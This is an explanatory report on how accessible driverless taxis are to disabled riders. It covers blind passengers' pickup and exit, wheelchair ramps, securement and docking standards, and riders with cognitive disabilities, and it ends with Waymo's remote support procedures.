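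The rider starts the assistant by pressing a touchscreen icon that she can't find by feel, and the screen's layout changes with the number of passengers and where they sit. Motional put three physical keys under its screen, marked with the raised outlines of a square, a circle and a triangle, and designed them with blind and low-vision people. A service could also put every control in its phone app, where the rider's screen reader already works. The people in Fink and colleagues' research said they wanted to use their own phones. Offering both physical keys and app controls would be better still. For *Don't Keep Us Out of the Revolution!* (2024), Heuser interviewed eight representatives of disability advocacy organizations and concluded that a fully accessible robotaxi would offer visual, audible and tactile ways to do everything from ordering the ride to communicating with the car.

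Blind riders generally prefer a voice to touch signals. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied 16 blind and low-vision Australians, seven of them totally blind, in groups of up to three. Each group rode a set route in a van whose driver never spoke to them, to imitate an automated car. In the laboratory afterwards, participants handled six objects representing different kinds of touch signal, such as a vibrating coin, a heat pad and soft clay. They began with considerable faith in automated cars but wanted information during the ride to turn this into trust. Touch signals helped only when it was clear what they meant and how to respond. Because participants judged materials such as clay and magnets instead of working devices, the study is better evidence of what they want to know than of how well a touch display might work.

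### Getting out and finding the entrance

When the car stops, a sighted passenger takes two or three seconds to find the building, check for bicycles and pick a path. A blind passenger needs the same information in words. Participants in Fink and colleagues' research most wanted to hear about hazards, obstacles and which side to get out on.

In *Light My Way*, Meinhardt, von Abel and colleagues (2025) built PathFinder, a device to help passengers leave the car, and tested it against spoken descriptions. It is an oval panel, about a foot wide, between the seat and the car window. A pointer moves along its edge to show the direction of the destination. Each of its five buttons represents a sector outside the door and rises if there is an obstacle there. A short press names the obstacle, and a long press adds its distance. PathFinder also gives automatic spoken warnings of passing cyclists and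 pedestrians.

Sixteen people with between zero and 14 percent of normal sight tried the panel and a speech-only version in a real car seat beside a real door, with three large monitors showing either a busy city street or a quiet country one. They found the panel less mentally demanding, with an average score of 7.75 against 11.09 for speech alone. The two versions did not differ significantly in usability or in how well people felt they understood their surroundings. With speech alone, people felt somewhat less safe in the city than in the country, but with the panel their ratings were nearly the same in both.

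These results are promising but modest. Five of the 16 participants had helped shape the device in an earlier workshop, so they may have been inclined to like it. Nobody opened the door or walked anywhere. The street was simulated and the software had complete data about it, whereas a real car would have to detect the trash can. One man found the buttons so distracting that he could not concentrate on the voice.

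The preference for voice in the Australian study is consistent with this. Touch seems to work for showing where things are, and speech for nearly everything else. A raised button on the left that stands for a tree on the left is easy to interpret, unlike a vibration whose meaning the rider has to memorize.

Using the panel, participants took an average of 1 minute 46 seconds to feel ready to get out, compared with 1 minute 57 seconds using speech alone. A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane or leaves quickly for its next customer does not give them that much time. To let blind passengers leave safely, an operator has to choose stopping places where the car can stand for two minutes.

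One participant was confused by "left" and "right" in the descriptions and would have preferred directions relative to the way the car was traveling. The problem would be worse in a Zoox cabin, where the seats face each other and one passenger's left is the other's right.

After the ride, Waymo's "Find my destination" feature gives walking directions in the app, and a support agent can give directions by phone. Like the directions to the car, the app's directions are likely to be least precise over the last few yards, where a blind visitor is looking for one door in a long wall. The agent can ask questions and adapt, but once the car has driven off, the agent has only the rider's phone and the rider's description to work from.

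The passenger should also run a hand over the seat before closing the door, because there is no driver to notice anything left behind. Waymo says it may use its cabin cameras to spot forgotten items, but one person in the Foundation's survey pointed out that the car leaves for its next passenger with the lost item inside.

### Why blind riders want a service that they rate lower

In the Foundation's survey, blind and low-vision people were about four times as likely as sighted people to call autonomous vehicles extremely important. But only 49 percent of those who had ridden in one found it fully accessible, compared with 75 percent of riders with no disability.

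The two findings come from different questions put to different groups. About 21 percent of respondents, or some 360 people, were blind or had low vision, and all of them could say how important the technology was. Only the 35 of them who had ridden could rate the experience, and 17 of those said it was fully accessible. With so few people, the true share among blind and low-vision riders could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds, though the gap between them and sighted riders was statistically significant.

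People also judge the two questions by different standards. They tend to judge "fully accessible" against a ride with no obstacles and "important" against the way they travel now, and 83 percent of the blind and low-vision respondents did not drive. Not driving explains much of the enthusiasm in the whole sample, since 37 percent of nondrivers called the technology extremely important, compared with 11 percent of drivers. A blind woman who searched for the car for four minutes and then rode home alone with her dog could truthfully answer both "not fully accessible" and "extremely important".

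Practice may narrow the gap. Kevin Chao, who is blind, had taken more than 60 rides with Tesla, Waymo and Zoox when he described them on a Blind Abilities podcast (2026). He is an early adopter who gives the companies feedback, so his experience shows what is possible for a determined user but is little evidence of how a 75-year-old who has just lost her sight would manage.

Price also limits the benefit. Only 36 percent of disabled people who had tried an autonomous vehicle said they could afford to ride in one whenever they wanted or needed to, and 22 percent could not afford to ride again. The respondents were better educated and more often employed than disabled Americans in general, so rides are probably less affordable for the wider group than these figures suggest.

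### One trip to a clinic

Suppose a blind woman with a guide dog has a ten o'clock appointment in a large medical building. At 9:15 she books a Waymo from her kitchen, with Descriptive announcements and the setting that minimizes walking already on.

A driverless car stops on a blind passenger's side of the street but four houses away, because a delivery truck is in the way. A human driver would have pulled up beside the truck and come to her gate, or at least called to say where he was. She starts the walking directions, and her guide dog leads her around trash cans that aren't on the map. Near the car, she has it play a melody and follows the sound until her hand touches the front fender. A driver would have told her where the door was. She feels her way back to the handle, gets in, settles the dog on the floor and presses "Start ride".

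She needs little help for the next 20 minutes. The car stops once for road work, and she waits for an announcement to explain why. If none comes, she calls support instead of asking a driver.

Patient vans fill the clinic's driveway, so the car stops on the street at the side of the building. A sighted passenger could see the entrance around the corner, but a blind passenger first has to find out that she isn't at the entrance. A driver would have waited for a van to leave, or explained the problem and walked her in. He would also have checked his mirror before she opened the door. The car's sensors can detect bicycles in every direction, but that protects her only if she hears a warning before she steps out.

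A blind passenger may follow the app's directions to the right address and find only a wall with a locked fire door. She can call support, and if the map shows the entrance around the corner, the agent can tell her to follow the wall and turn right there. Her guide dog can find the door once she is close. A passerby may instead offer an arm to guide her.

A driver would have helped the passenger for perhaps five minutes of the trip, nearly all of it at the pickup and drop-off curbs. If the lack of that help makes her late, Waymo will still record a completed ride to the correct address, and will learn that she was late only if she reports it.

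## Getting a wheelchair in and holding it in place

A rider whose wheelchair does not fit in the car needs a different vehicle, with equipment that does the lifting and fastening a driver does now. Better directions and a more patient support agent would not help this rider, though they would solve much of a blind passenger's trouble at the curb.

About 5 million Americans use wheelchairs or scooters, according to *A Literature Review of Wheelchair Transportation Safety Relevant to Automated Vehicles* (2022), from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI). Its percentages, from a 2017 federal travel survey, work out to roughly 3 million people with manual wheelchairs, 1 million with power wheelchairs and 1.1 million with scooters. These figures do not show how many people could transfer to a car seat, so they are only an upper limit on the number of riders who need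 a WAV.

### Ramps, floors and doors

*Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) Accessibility Specifications for Transportation Vehicles* (eCFR, 1991) sets the federal design rules for accessible buses and vans, which would be the starting point for designing a driverless wheelchair-accessible vehicle. A vehicle up to 22 feet long needs a ramp or lift, at least 56 inches of headroom at the door, and one wheelchair space of 30 by 48 inches with equipment to hold the chair in place.

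A ramp must support 600 pounds, with a safety factor of three. Kelsey Brickl's 388-pound chair leaves 212 pounds of that for her and anything she carries. Many adults weigh more than that, so an operator that treated 600 pounds as the maximum load would turn away some people with heavy chairs.

Slope is harder to get right. A slope of 1:4 means the ramp climbs one inch for every four inches it covers along the ground. If a van's floor is 14 inches above the street, a ramp climbs 14 inches from the street but only 8 from a 6-inch curb.

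| Slope | Reach needed to the street | Reach needed to a 6-inch curb |
|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 56 inches | 32 inches |
| 1:6 | 84 inches | 48 inches |
| 1:8 | 112 inches | 64 inches |
| 1:12 | 168 inches | 96 inches |

The current rules allow a ramp slope of up to 1:4 down to the street, so this van needs a ramp at least 56 inches long. At the curb, the limit depends on the height of the van's floor above the curb. For this van the limit is 1:8, which requires a 64-inch ramp, so a 56-inch ramp would be legal in the street but too steep on the sidewalk. Ramps into buildings usually have to meet 1:12, which would require a 14-foot ramp from this van to the street.

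Even the legal slopes are steep for someone pushing her own chair. In its *Updated ADA Accessibility Guidelines for Buses and Vans* (2016), the U.S. Access Board, the federal agency that drafts these standards, concluded from years of field experience that 1:4 ramps are difficult to use and raise safety concerns, and it lowered the limit to 1:6 for both streets and curbs. The change isn't binding until the Department of Transportation adopts it, and in August 2026 the department's rules still allowed 1:4. A company designing a vehicle today should still plan for 1:6, which requires 84 inches of ramp for the van in the example.

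Batteries make all of this harder in electric cars. Companies that convert minivans for wheelchair users replace the entire floor with a lower, reinforced one. Most electric cars have the battery under the floor, so the floor can't be lowered this way. Streetsblog reported in September that these batteries get in the way of ramps as fleets go electric. Federal limits on ramp slope tighten in steps, so a slightly higher floor can require a much longer ramp. With a floor 15 inches above the street, the limit is 1:8 and a ramp to the curb needs to be 72 inches. If the battery raises the floor one more inch, the limit becomes 1:12 and the ramp needs to be 120 inches.

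A lift avoids the slope. Klinich, Orton and colleagues installed one in an electric van for *Independent Safety for Wheelchair Users in Automated Vehicles* (2022), a project by UMTRI and the self-driving shuttle company May Mobility. They used a 2021 Ford Transit with batteries under its floor. The lift slides into the side doorway on motorized tracks when a rider needs it and out of the way afterward. Wheelchair access is therefore possible in a vehicle with a floor battery, though the Transit is much larger than any robotaxi now on the road.

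Lifts are hard to use without a driver because federal rules require the operator to keep pressing the control for as long as the platform moves, which protects the person on it. Some riders could hold the control themselves, but many power-chair users lack the hand strength. The lift must also have an emergency method of lowering an occupant when the power fails. In a driverless van nobody is there to use it, so the rider has to wait inside until somebody comes. The rules allow other designs case by case if they give equal or better access, so a company could propose one better suited to a van without a driver.

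A passenger in a wheelchair also needs enough clear sidewalk to board. The ramp has raised edges to keep wheels from slipping off, so the passenger can only roll on from the far end. If the ramp reaches 64 inches across the sidewalk and the chair is 48 inches long, boarding takes more than nine feet of clear pavement. A six-foot sidewalk would leave 8 inches beyond the end of the ramp. Human drivers move up to a driveway or a wider stretch, or let the passenger board from the street on a quiet block. A driverless car's software would need a separate map of stopping places for passengers with wheelchairs, because a spot that suits someone on foot may not have room for a ramp and wheelchair.

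Ordinary cars are also too low. A doorway with 56 inches of headroom fits about 95 percent of people in manual and power chairs but not the tallest scooter users. The top of that doorway is 70 inches above the street if the floor is 14 inches high, and Waymo's Jaguar is about 62 inches tall. According to the Michigan review, converters commonly raise the cabin by 8 to 10 inches.

The legal minimum space for a wheelchair, 30 by 48 inches, is based on wheelchairs of the 1970s. In *Development of an Automated Wheelchair Tiedown Restraint System* (2022), Klinich, Manary and colleagues gave volunteers up to 60 inches of length to maneuver in, and the volunteers used all of it in about three-quarters of the trials. Those in power chairs managed within 48 inches only 6 percent of the time. A vehicle with the legal minimum may therefore have room for the parked chair but not for turning it into position.

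### Straps, docking and rear-facing spaces

A loose wheelchair is dangerous even if the car never crashes. Early automated vehicles can brake in an emergency at up to 1 g, according to the Michigan review, whereas human drivers rarely exceed 0.4 g. Another vehicle can also hit an automated car, however well it drives. The standard crash test for wheelchair equipment simulates a 30-mile-per-hour frontal impact with a peak deceleration of about 20 g. At that level, a chair like Brickl's would pull on its anchors with nearly 7,800 pounds of force. Federal rules require anchors in a van to hold 5,000 pounds per chair, so a van that meets them may not hold the heaviest chairs in a severe crash.

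Vans and buses usually hold a wheelchair in place with four straps. The driver hooks them to strong points on the chair and the floor, tightens them, and then threads the lap and shoulder belt around the armrests and across the passenger. The straps work with a wide range of chairs, but few riders can attach them alone, and many dislike having a stranger reach across their bodies to fasten the belt.

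Crash investigations show that wheelchair tiedowns usually hold, but passengers often aren't belted correctly. The Michigan review summarizes a study of 69 incidents, nearly all of them crashes, involving 74 people riding in wheelchairs. The tiedown was used properly in 81 percent of cases, and only one failed. Only 29 percent of the passengers were wearing a lap and shoulder belt correctly. Sixty-two percent had serious injuries, and 10 died. Researchers tend to investigate the worse crashes, so these figures don't represent the average crash. But a driverless operator should be at least as concerned with belting the passenger as with securing the chair.

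People who drive their own vans from a wheelchair often use a docking station instead. They roll forward until a bolt under the chair locks into a device on the floor. They can do this without help, but installers match the hardware to one chair and one van. The bolt hangs low enough to catch on door thresholds, and a change in tire pressure can spoil the alignment. In one study, half the users needed several attempts to dock. The system has done reasonably well in crash tests. When federal researchers crashed two minivans with a power chair docked in the driver's position, the back of the chair failed, but the driver's airbag reduced the risk of head and chest injury. A shared car that carries many different wheelchairs cannot rely on hardware matched to one chair.

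Some city buses have a rear-facing space where the passenger backs up to a padded barrier, which stops the chair from rolling toward the front of the bus when it brakes. Any chair fits. In a bus study reported by School Transportation News, some participants liked needing no extra hardware, but others were uncomfortable riding backward or could not see their stop. The design depends on the weight of the bus, which makes crashes less violent for the people inside, and the barriers are not strong enough for a vehicle the size of a minivan. Federal rules allow a chair to face backward in a short van, but it still needs securement that meets the 5,000-pound requirement.

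| Method | Who does the work | Chairs it fits | Crash evidence | Use in a driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four straps and a separate belt | Driver or attendant | Most | Held in 30 mph tests; one failure in 69 investigated incidents | Only with an attendant |
| Bolt under the chair | Rider | One chair matched to one van | Held in federal minivan tests, though the chair's back failed | Private vans only |
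| Rear-facing space with a barrier | Rider | Any | Too weak for vehicles the size of a minivan | Large buses and shuttles |
| Shared docking standard with an automatic belt | Rider, by pressing two controls | Only chairs with added hardware | Passed frontal tests on four chair models | Yes, in prototypes |

### The shared docking standard

The Universal Docking Interface Geometry (UDIG) is a standard shape for connecting wheelchairs to vehicles, much like the standard hitch that lets truck drivers connect any tractor to any trailer. UMTRI's *UDIG* explains that it fixes only the shape and position of the parts that meet, so manufacturers can design the rest of the chair and the vehicle equipment as they choose. The chair has two short vertical tubes at the back, less than an inch thick and about 8 inches off the floor. The rider backs in until the tubes touch the docking station, then presses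 a control that moves two hooks outward to grip them. The attachments on the chair do not stick out behind the rear wheels or reduce ground clearance.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh tried an early version on a bus. Twenty people took a 15-minute ride with each of three methods: four straps, a rear-facing space and automatic docking. Fourteen preferred docking because it was secure and they could use it alone, but they thought having to add hardware to the chair was a barrier.

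Docking secures the wheelchair but doesn't fasten the rider's belt, so the Michigan team built an arm to do that. The arm holds the belt out of the way while the rider backs in. When the rider presses another control, the arm swings down across their body, drawing the lap belt over the pelvis, and latches to the floor.

In their laboratory study, Klinich and colleagues had eight wheelchair users try the equipment in 59 trials across two vehicle mockups. Getting in, docking and belting took just over two minutes on average, and getting out took about one. In 28 percent of trials, the volunteer had to reposition the chair after the first attempt to dock. Two people with limited use of their hands could not work the controls. In both of the belt layouts the team examined most closely, the lap belt fit acceptably on only three volunteers. Some slouched because of their disability, and one kept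 moving the belt up onto her abdomen, where it can injure internal organs in a crash. A follow-up with 10 wheelchair users, funded by Toyota and described in UMTRI's *Volunteer Evaluation of AWTORS*, also found that getting in, docking and belting took just over two minutes on average.

The next version, the electric Transit, was a finalist in the Inclusive Design Challenge, a competition the U.S. Department of Transportation opened in 2020 for ideas to make automated vehicles usable by disabled people. A team led by Purdue University won the $1 million first prize in 2022 with a different design. For the Transit, Klinich and colleagues replaced the small controls with soft raised buttons that a rider can press with a fist. They also added screens showing the hooks and the tubes from above, so the rider can line them up without turning around. Paratransit drivers suggested marking the floor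 with yellow tape, and the team did so.

Twelve people took rides of 10 to 12 minutes in the Transit. After leaving the lift, those using the power chair needed just over three minutes on average to be ready to go. Moving into place took about two minutes, docking 12 seconds and the belt 50 seconds. Getting out took a little under two minutes. A driverless WAV would therefore spend about five minutes per ride at the curb, not counting the lift, and would need places where it could legally wait that long.

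About half of the volunteers had acceptable belt fit. The lap belt was too high in 8 of 31 trials, usually because the rider had not routed the shoulder belt under the armrest. Fit was worse for heavier people, and the heaviest volunteer could not get the belt under the armrests of the power chair. Until a machine can position the belts reliably, a lap belt fixed to the wheelchair may be better, and manufacturers already offer crash-tested ones on some chairs. The rider or a caregiver could fasten it at home without hurrying, and the vehicle would need to supply only the shoulder belt.

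Neither Michigan study included anyone who cannot transfer, because volunteers had to move into the researchers' specially equipped chairs. This gap matters more than the studies' small size. Riders like Brickl, who have the most to gain from docking, have not tried it, and they often have less strength and hand control than the volunteers. Only three of the 12 people who rode in the van normally use a power chair.

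The crash results are stronger. *Dynamic Performance of Add-On UDIG Wheelchair Attachments for Four Commercial Wheelchairs* (2023), by Manary, Boyle and colleagues, reports frontal crash tests at about 30 miles per hour with attachments bolted to two manual and two power chairs. All the tests met the limits for movement of the chair and the dummy, and none of the attachments failed, though some bent slightly. The peak load at each of the four measuring points on the anchors was 600 to 1,000 pounds with the manual chairs and 2,300 to 4,600 pounds with the power chairs. Testing an anchor only with manual chairs therefore doesn't show that it would hold a power chair in a crash.

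Passengers need more than a secured wheelchair in a side impact. When a car hits the far side of the van, the passenger tips sideways out of the shoulder belt, and no belt arrangement in the team's simulations kept her safely in the chair. The airbag supplier ZF designed a bag that drops from the middle of the ceiling to catch her, and it limited the dummy's sideways movement in a sled test. Manary and colleagues also simulated a hit on the passenger's own side. The attachments held, but the dummy struck a padded wall and its head acceleration peaked at 197 g, compared with the 80 g allowed by the frontal standard. As of May 2025, voluntary wheelchair standards covered only frontal and rear crashes, according to *Development of a Generic Nearside Impact Test Fixture for Evaluating In-Vehicle Crashworthiness* (2025). A wheelchair space could therefore meet every crash standard without any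 evidence of how it performs in a side impact.

The largest obstacle to docking is the lack of compatible wheelchairs. As of 2022, nobody sold a product with UDIG hardware. Wheelchair makers have little reason to add it while no vehicle has the hooks, and a robotaxi company that installed the hooks would have almost no customers able to use them. The added weight also matters to people who push their own chairs all day. The Michigan team has cut the attachments for manual chairs to about two pounds, but those for the power chairs weighed roughly 10 and 14 pounds. The geometry may also change. According to UMTRI's *UDIG Geometry Analysis*, manufacturers think manual chairs would work better with the tubes closer to the rider's center of gravity, but the batteries on power chairs limit how far forward the tubes can go.

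A robotaxi operator could start before the wheelchair industry acts by paying to equip the chairs of regular riders in one city. The attachments go on with standard bolts near the strap points that crash-tested chairs already have. But UMTRI has designs for only five models, many chairs have never been crash-tested, and visitors would arrive without the hardware. The Transit's floor tracks took both the hooks and ordinary straps, so an on-board attendant could fasten any chair that cannot dock. If an operator installed only the hooks, most wheelchair users still could not ride safely, even if they could get in.

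### Riders who move to a car seat

Transferring to a vehicle seat is the safer choice for people who can do it, because a car's seats, belts and airbags are designed to work together. The Michigan review calls it best practice. Under Federal Transit Administration guidance, however, transit operators may suggest a transfer but may not require one. When Klinich and colleagues collected their 12 volunteers from home in the Transit, they offered each a choice between a vehicle seat and the person's own wheelchair. All 12 were able to transfer, but five stayed in their wheelchairs. An operator that counts everyone who can transfer as a customer for its ordinary cars will therefore overestimate how many people will use them.

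Seat height is the first concern for riders who transfer. Sliding from a wheelchair to a car seat is easiest when the two are level. If the car seat is higher, the rider has to lift herself with her arms to get in, and if it is lower, she has to do so to get out. Electrek's *Tesla says it's building a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi in Texas* reports that Tesla promoted the Cybercab's wheelchair-height seat in July, and objects that a two-seater a passenger has to climb into is not meaningfully accessible. The seat is an improvement for someone with strong arms, but it doesn't help her get the wheelchair off the sidewalk and into the car.

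A powered trunk helps people who can walk a few steps, because they can fold the chair, lift it in, and hold on to the car while they walk to the door. This group includes many older people who use a wheelchair only for longer distances. A powered trunk does not help paraplegic riders, who can't reach it from the car seat. If the car leaves at the end of the trip with the wheelchair still in the trunk, the rider may be unable to move from the spot, so the software should check that the trunk is empty before the car pulls away.

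Someone who cannot walk but has strong arms may be able to load the chair herself. Many paraplegic drivers do this every day in their own cars by transferring to the seat, taking the wheels off, and pulling the frame across their laps onto the next seat. To do the same in a robotaxi, a rider needs a light chair, a wide door, an empty seat beside her, and a car that waits until she has finished. In the Cybercab the chair would take the only other seat, so she could not bring a companion. The rider also has to secure the chair, because in a 20 g crash a loose 25-pound chair hits whatever is in front of it with about 500 pounds of force. Running the spare seat belt through the frame would help, and an operator could provide a strap for this at almost no cost.

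More automated equipment already exists for private cars. The US trade association for mobility equipment dealers has guidelines for loaders that put a wheelchair on the roof, and for powered seats that move to meet a docked wheelchair. Dealers fit each device for one owner and one chair. According to the Michigan review, a driverless car for people who move from their wheelchair to a car seat would need an automated way to stow and secure the chair and any transfer aids. Nobody has demonstrated such a system in a robotaxi.

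Operators could also send helpers on request, but each trip would need one at the pickup to load the chair and another at the destination before the passenger arrives, because she cannot get out without help. A human driver does both jobs. A helper who rode along could too, but the service would then have an attendant on board. Sending people to both curbs will usually cost more than sending a car with a driver, and the rider has to wait if either helper is late. This option makes most sense for trips to places that already have staff at the door, such as hospitals, airports and hotels. An operator could train those staff to unload a wheelchair and tell them when the car is five minutes away. The trip home would still need someone at the other end.

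A rider who cannot lift their folding wheelchair still needs a person to load it, and the law already requires taxi drivers to help.

### Vehicles built, promised and dropped

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, came closest to a driverless WAV in the United States. In 2023 it presented a version of its cabin with a ramp and a wheelchair space. GM abandoned the vehicle when it stopped funding Cruise in 2024, according to Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These*. The vehicle was canceled because of the company's other troubles, which is not evidence that the ramp or the wheelchair space failed.

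Zoox designed its cabin from scratch, but it cannot take a wheelchair, according to Streetsblog. This is the clearest case of the mistake that Riggs and Pande warned designers about in 2021, because Zoox was not constrained by a carmaker's earlier decisions.

At a District of Columbia Council hearing in July 2026, Tesla policy advisor India Herdman said that a purpose-built wheelchair-accessible vehicle was "an active product being built by Tesla in Texas". The council was considering whether to let robotaxis into the city. Herdman gave no date, and Tesla has published no specifications. Electrek suspects that she meant the Robovan, a bus-sized vehicle for up to 20 people. Tesla unveiled it in October 2024 and has not announced a price or schedule since. A large van with a flat floor would suit a ramp and a docking station well. For now, the accessibility page in Tesla's app sends riders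 to other companies.

Outside the United States, most self-driving vehicles with wheelchair access have been shuttles. Toyota's electric e-Palette, which has a low floor and a powered ramp, carried athletes around the Paralympic village in Tokyo in 2021 with an operator on board. In January 2023 the German company Holon presented a 15-person electric shuttle with an automated ramp and automated wheelchair securement. Both show that designers can combine batteries, a low floor and a ramp if they plan for them from the start, though neither vehicle is a car that picks riders up at home on request.

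Waymo says it would use an accessible vehicle if it could buy one. Its spokesman Matthew Walsh told the same council hearing that the company had not found an electric vehicle that was fully wheelchair-accessible and could also take its technology, NOTUS reported. Waymo has held this position since at least 2022, when a representative said it was "building a driver, not a vehicle", according to Corbin Girnus.

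The statement about the market is probably true. Converted minivans depend on cutting the floor, which an electric car does not allow, and van converters have no experience with the sensors, computers and controls a robotaxi needs. But the statement is a weak explanation for the whole fleet, because Waymo and Zeekr built the Ojai for robotaxi service and had an opportunity to include a taller door, a ramp and one space without a fixed seat. Those features would have cost money and probably reduced the number of passenger seats. A company might decide against them for those reasons, but that is not evidence that nobody could build the vehicle.

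Jonathan Rogers, who runs the District's for-hire vehicle department, found Waymo's argument "a little ironic". Taxi companies there do not manufacture cars either, and mostly do not own them, yet the city requires a fifth of their fleets to be wheelchair-accessible. Waymo accepts only electric vehicles, which rules out some that taxi companies can use. If it dropped that requirement for just a few hundred vans, it could choose from the same lowered-floor minivans that taxi drivers use, though it would still have to fit them with its sensors and with docking equipment that nobody yet sells.

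## Cognitive disabilities, and getting help when there is no driver on board

A man with an intellectual disability may find the right car, sit down and fasten his belt without help, but panic when the car stops behind a garbage truck. Someone then has to reassure him so that he doesn't get out in the middle of the street.

Other passengers need help at other points in the trip. Someone with dementia may forget during the ride where she is going. An autistic passenger may plan the whole trip himself but find a detour or a repeated chime unbearable. A brain injury can leave a person fluent in conversation but too impulsive or tired to cope with a changed drop-off point. Someone who has panic attacks may only need to know that she can get out whenever she wants.

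In the table below, "interface" means the app, the cabin screen and the recorded speech, and "carer" means a relative, friend or paid helper who follows the trip on a phone.

| Need | What an interface can do | What a carer can do from a distance | Is a person on the spot necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Offer picture buttons for a few saved places | Save the places or book the ride | No |
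| Finding the right car | Greet the rider by name | Phone the rider | If the rider stays indoors or tries another car |
| Fastening the belt | Remind and demonstrate | Remind | If the rider cannot do it |
| Understanding a stop or detour | Explain it in short, plain words | Reassure by phone | If the rider is too upset to listen |
| Getting out in the right place | Prompt at the destination and warn before it | See on a map that the car has stopped elsewhere | If the rider gets out anyway |
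| Having someone notice distress | Very little, unless the rider presses a button | Only with video or a call | Usually |
| Preventing self-harm or a jump from the car | Very little | Very little | Yes |
| Being met at the door | Tell the carer when the car will arrive | Meet the car, or send somebody | Yes |

Interfaces work well for booking because a confused rider can take as long as she likes. They work less well later in the trip because most of them do nothing until the rider acts, and a help button is useful only to someone who realizes she needs help. A carer can partly make up for this, but only if he is free to watch his phone for the whole ride.

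### What researchers have learned from these riders

*How Children with Mild Intellectual Disability Experience Self-driving Buses* (Forsblad, Lindblad and colleagues, 2023) describes seven rides around a Swedish university campus with 16 children, whose average age was just under ten. The buses went no faster than 8 miles per hour. A safety driver and a researcher were always on board, along with any support people the children needed.

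Most of the children enjoyed the ride, and only two said they would not go again. But the adults gave them a lot of help. The safety drivers told the children where to sit, what the sounds meant and why the bus had stopped. One child yelled "Drive!" while the bus waited at an intersection, and another cried "Ow" three times when it braked hard. Some children could not fasten their seat belts. Those who struggled usually did not ask for help, and a support person stepped in. Remote support that relied on passengers to call would miss people like them.

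The Colorado company AbleLink has tried to provide more of the help through a phone app. *WayFinder Ride* (2025), the company's own account, describes an app for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. It is based on an earlier app that has guided people along bus and walking routes since 2011, showing a picture and a short instruction when the user reaches each landmark. According to U.S. DOT's *Inclusive Design Challenge* page, the new app adds one-touch phone calls and remote tracking, and a carer can set the destinations in advance through a dashboard. The new app won the competition's $700,000 second prize.

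AbleLink reports that people found the prototype significantly easier to use than comparable ride-hailing apps. During its brief study, the share willing to ride in a driverless vehicle rose from 18 to 82 percent. The company doesn't give the number of participants, which could have been as few as 11 based on those percentages. Participants may also have wanted to please the people showing them the app. The result suggests that explanation reduces fear, but it doesn't show that the participants could complete a ride alone.

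Autistic people have had even less say in the designs meant for them. *An Autonomous Driving System* (Padmanaban, Jachim and colleagues, 2021) began with interviews with one parent and two behavioral technicians, followed by a survey of 31 people, only two of whom were autistic. Respondents described passengers who hit themselves, took off their seat belts or tried to open the door. The interviews also showed that one adult often cannot both drive and look after the passenger, so an ordinary taxi would not solve the problem either.

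The team designed car windows that show calming scenery instead of the street, and an app with a video link to the carer. It reviewed the design over Zoom with the same three interviewees and no autistic people. Survey respondents also wanted restraints to prevent self-harm. If the passenger is alone in the car, a restraint they cannot open would be dangerous in a fire.

For dementia, the evidence comes from relatives and friends. In *Can Automated Vehicles Be Useful to Persons Living With Dementia?*, Haghzare, Delfi and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 current or former carers and asked them to imagine the person taking a fully automated car to a grocery store. The carers trusted the car less for that person than for themselves. One thought having no driver would "freak her right out". Another worried about the end of the ride: "You cannot just let the person [with dementia] out of a car."

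Several feared that the car would make wandering more dangerous, because one wrong address could take somebody anywhere in North America. They were thinking of privately owned cars. A robotaxi will not leave its service area, but a person could still get lost in a large city. They also saw benefits. One said the car would mean more freedom "for everyone in the care circle", and another thought her mother could visit friends again.

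Their comments suggest two cheap improvements. One man with dementia became distressed if his usual route changed, so an operator could offer the same route whenever traffic allows. Some carers thought people would cope better if they got used to the cars early in the disease, so an operator could work with memory clinics to offer accompanied first rides soon after diagnosis.

The evidence on blind riders is far stronger than the evidence on riders with cognitive disabilities. Researchers have surveyed hundreds of blind people, including some who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, and Ma and colleagues could draw on a series of earlier studies of blind passengers. In the studies of cognitive disability described here, only the 16 Swedish children are known to have ridden in a self-driving vehicle. Operators will have to ask adults with Down syndrome, and ride with them, to learn whether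 they can manage a robotaxi alone.

### Riders who would rather have no stranger in the car

Many disabled people see the driver's absence as an advantage, though carers tend to emphasize danger. In a study by Bennett, Vijaygopal and Kottasz (2018), *Willingness of People with Mental Health Disabilities to Travel in Driverless Vehicles*, charity volunteers asked 177 people in Britain with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities or mental health conditions to say everything that came to mind about driverless vehicles. The researchers used software to group the words in the answers. About 46 percent of the content concerned freedom, including freedom from uncooperative outsiders, 34 percent concerned fears such as feeling ill, getting lost or crashing, and the rest expressed curiosity.

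People with high general anxiety scored higher on both freedom and fear. The same person may therefore dread both dealing with a driver and being alone in the car. Those who already knew something about driverless vehicles were less afraid, which is consistent with AbleLink's result.

Miller, Chng and Cheah (2022), in *Understanding acceptance of shared autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 300 people in Singapore and held focus groups with 53. Their participants included autistic people and their carers, deaf people and wheelchair users. Every group ranked on-board staff as less important than other features, but participants wanted a live intercom. In Britain, University of Warwick researchers found that disabled people associated having no driver with greater freedom to travel, according to Warwick Science Park's *Self-driving cars will be part of the future*. Participants also described bad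 experiences with taxi drivers.

*Shared autonomous vehicles and inclusive mobility* (2026) found a different emphasis among older adults and people with reduced mobility, whose biggest obstacles to acceptance were accident risks and doubts about human help in an emergency. These findings are compatible if many riders want to be left alone until something goes wrong. Some riders would still miss the company, since advocates interviewed by Heuser pointed out that paratransit staff provide social contact that a robotaxi cannot.

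### How remote support works

Waymo describes its procedures in a Passenger Safety Plan that it filed with California's utilities regulator in January 2026. The Service Employees International Union reproduced the plan in its *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), which contains exhibits to a complaint against the company. The plan describes what Waymo expects its staff to do, but it is not evidence of how well they do it.

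A passenger can call staff by pressing a button on the cabin screen and talking through the car's microphone and speakers. A companion without an account can use the button too. The account holder can also phone, chat or email from the app, which has a separate button for dialing 911. Staff sometimes contact the passenger first, for example when a seat belt is not fastened. If the software detects a possible collision or another interruption, it alerts staff immediately.

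Waymo says staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. That figure doesn't cover the worst waits, and a citywide power failure could bring thousands of calls at once.

The agent receives live information about the trip and can look through the car's cameras. Waymo trains agents to do this when a disabled rider needs directions. The company may use the cabin cameras to help in an emergency, check whether passengers are following the rules and improve its products. It does not say that anyone watches each cabin throughout the ride.

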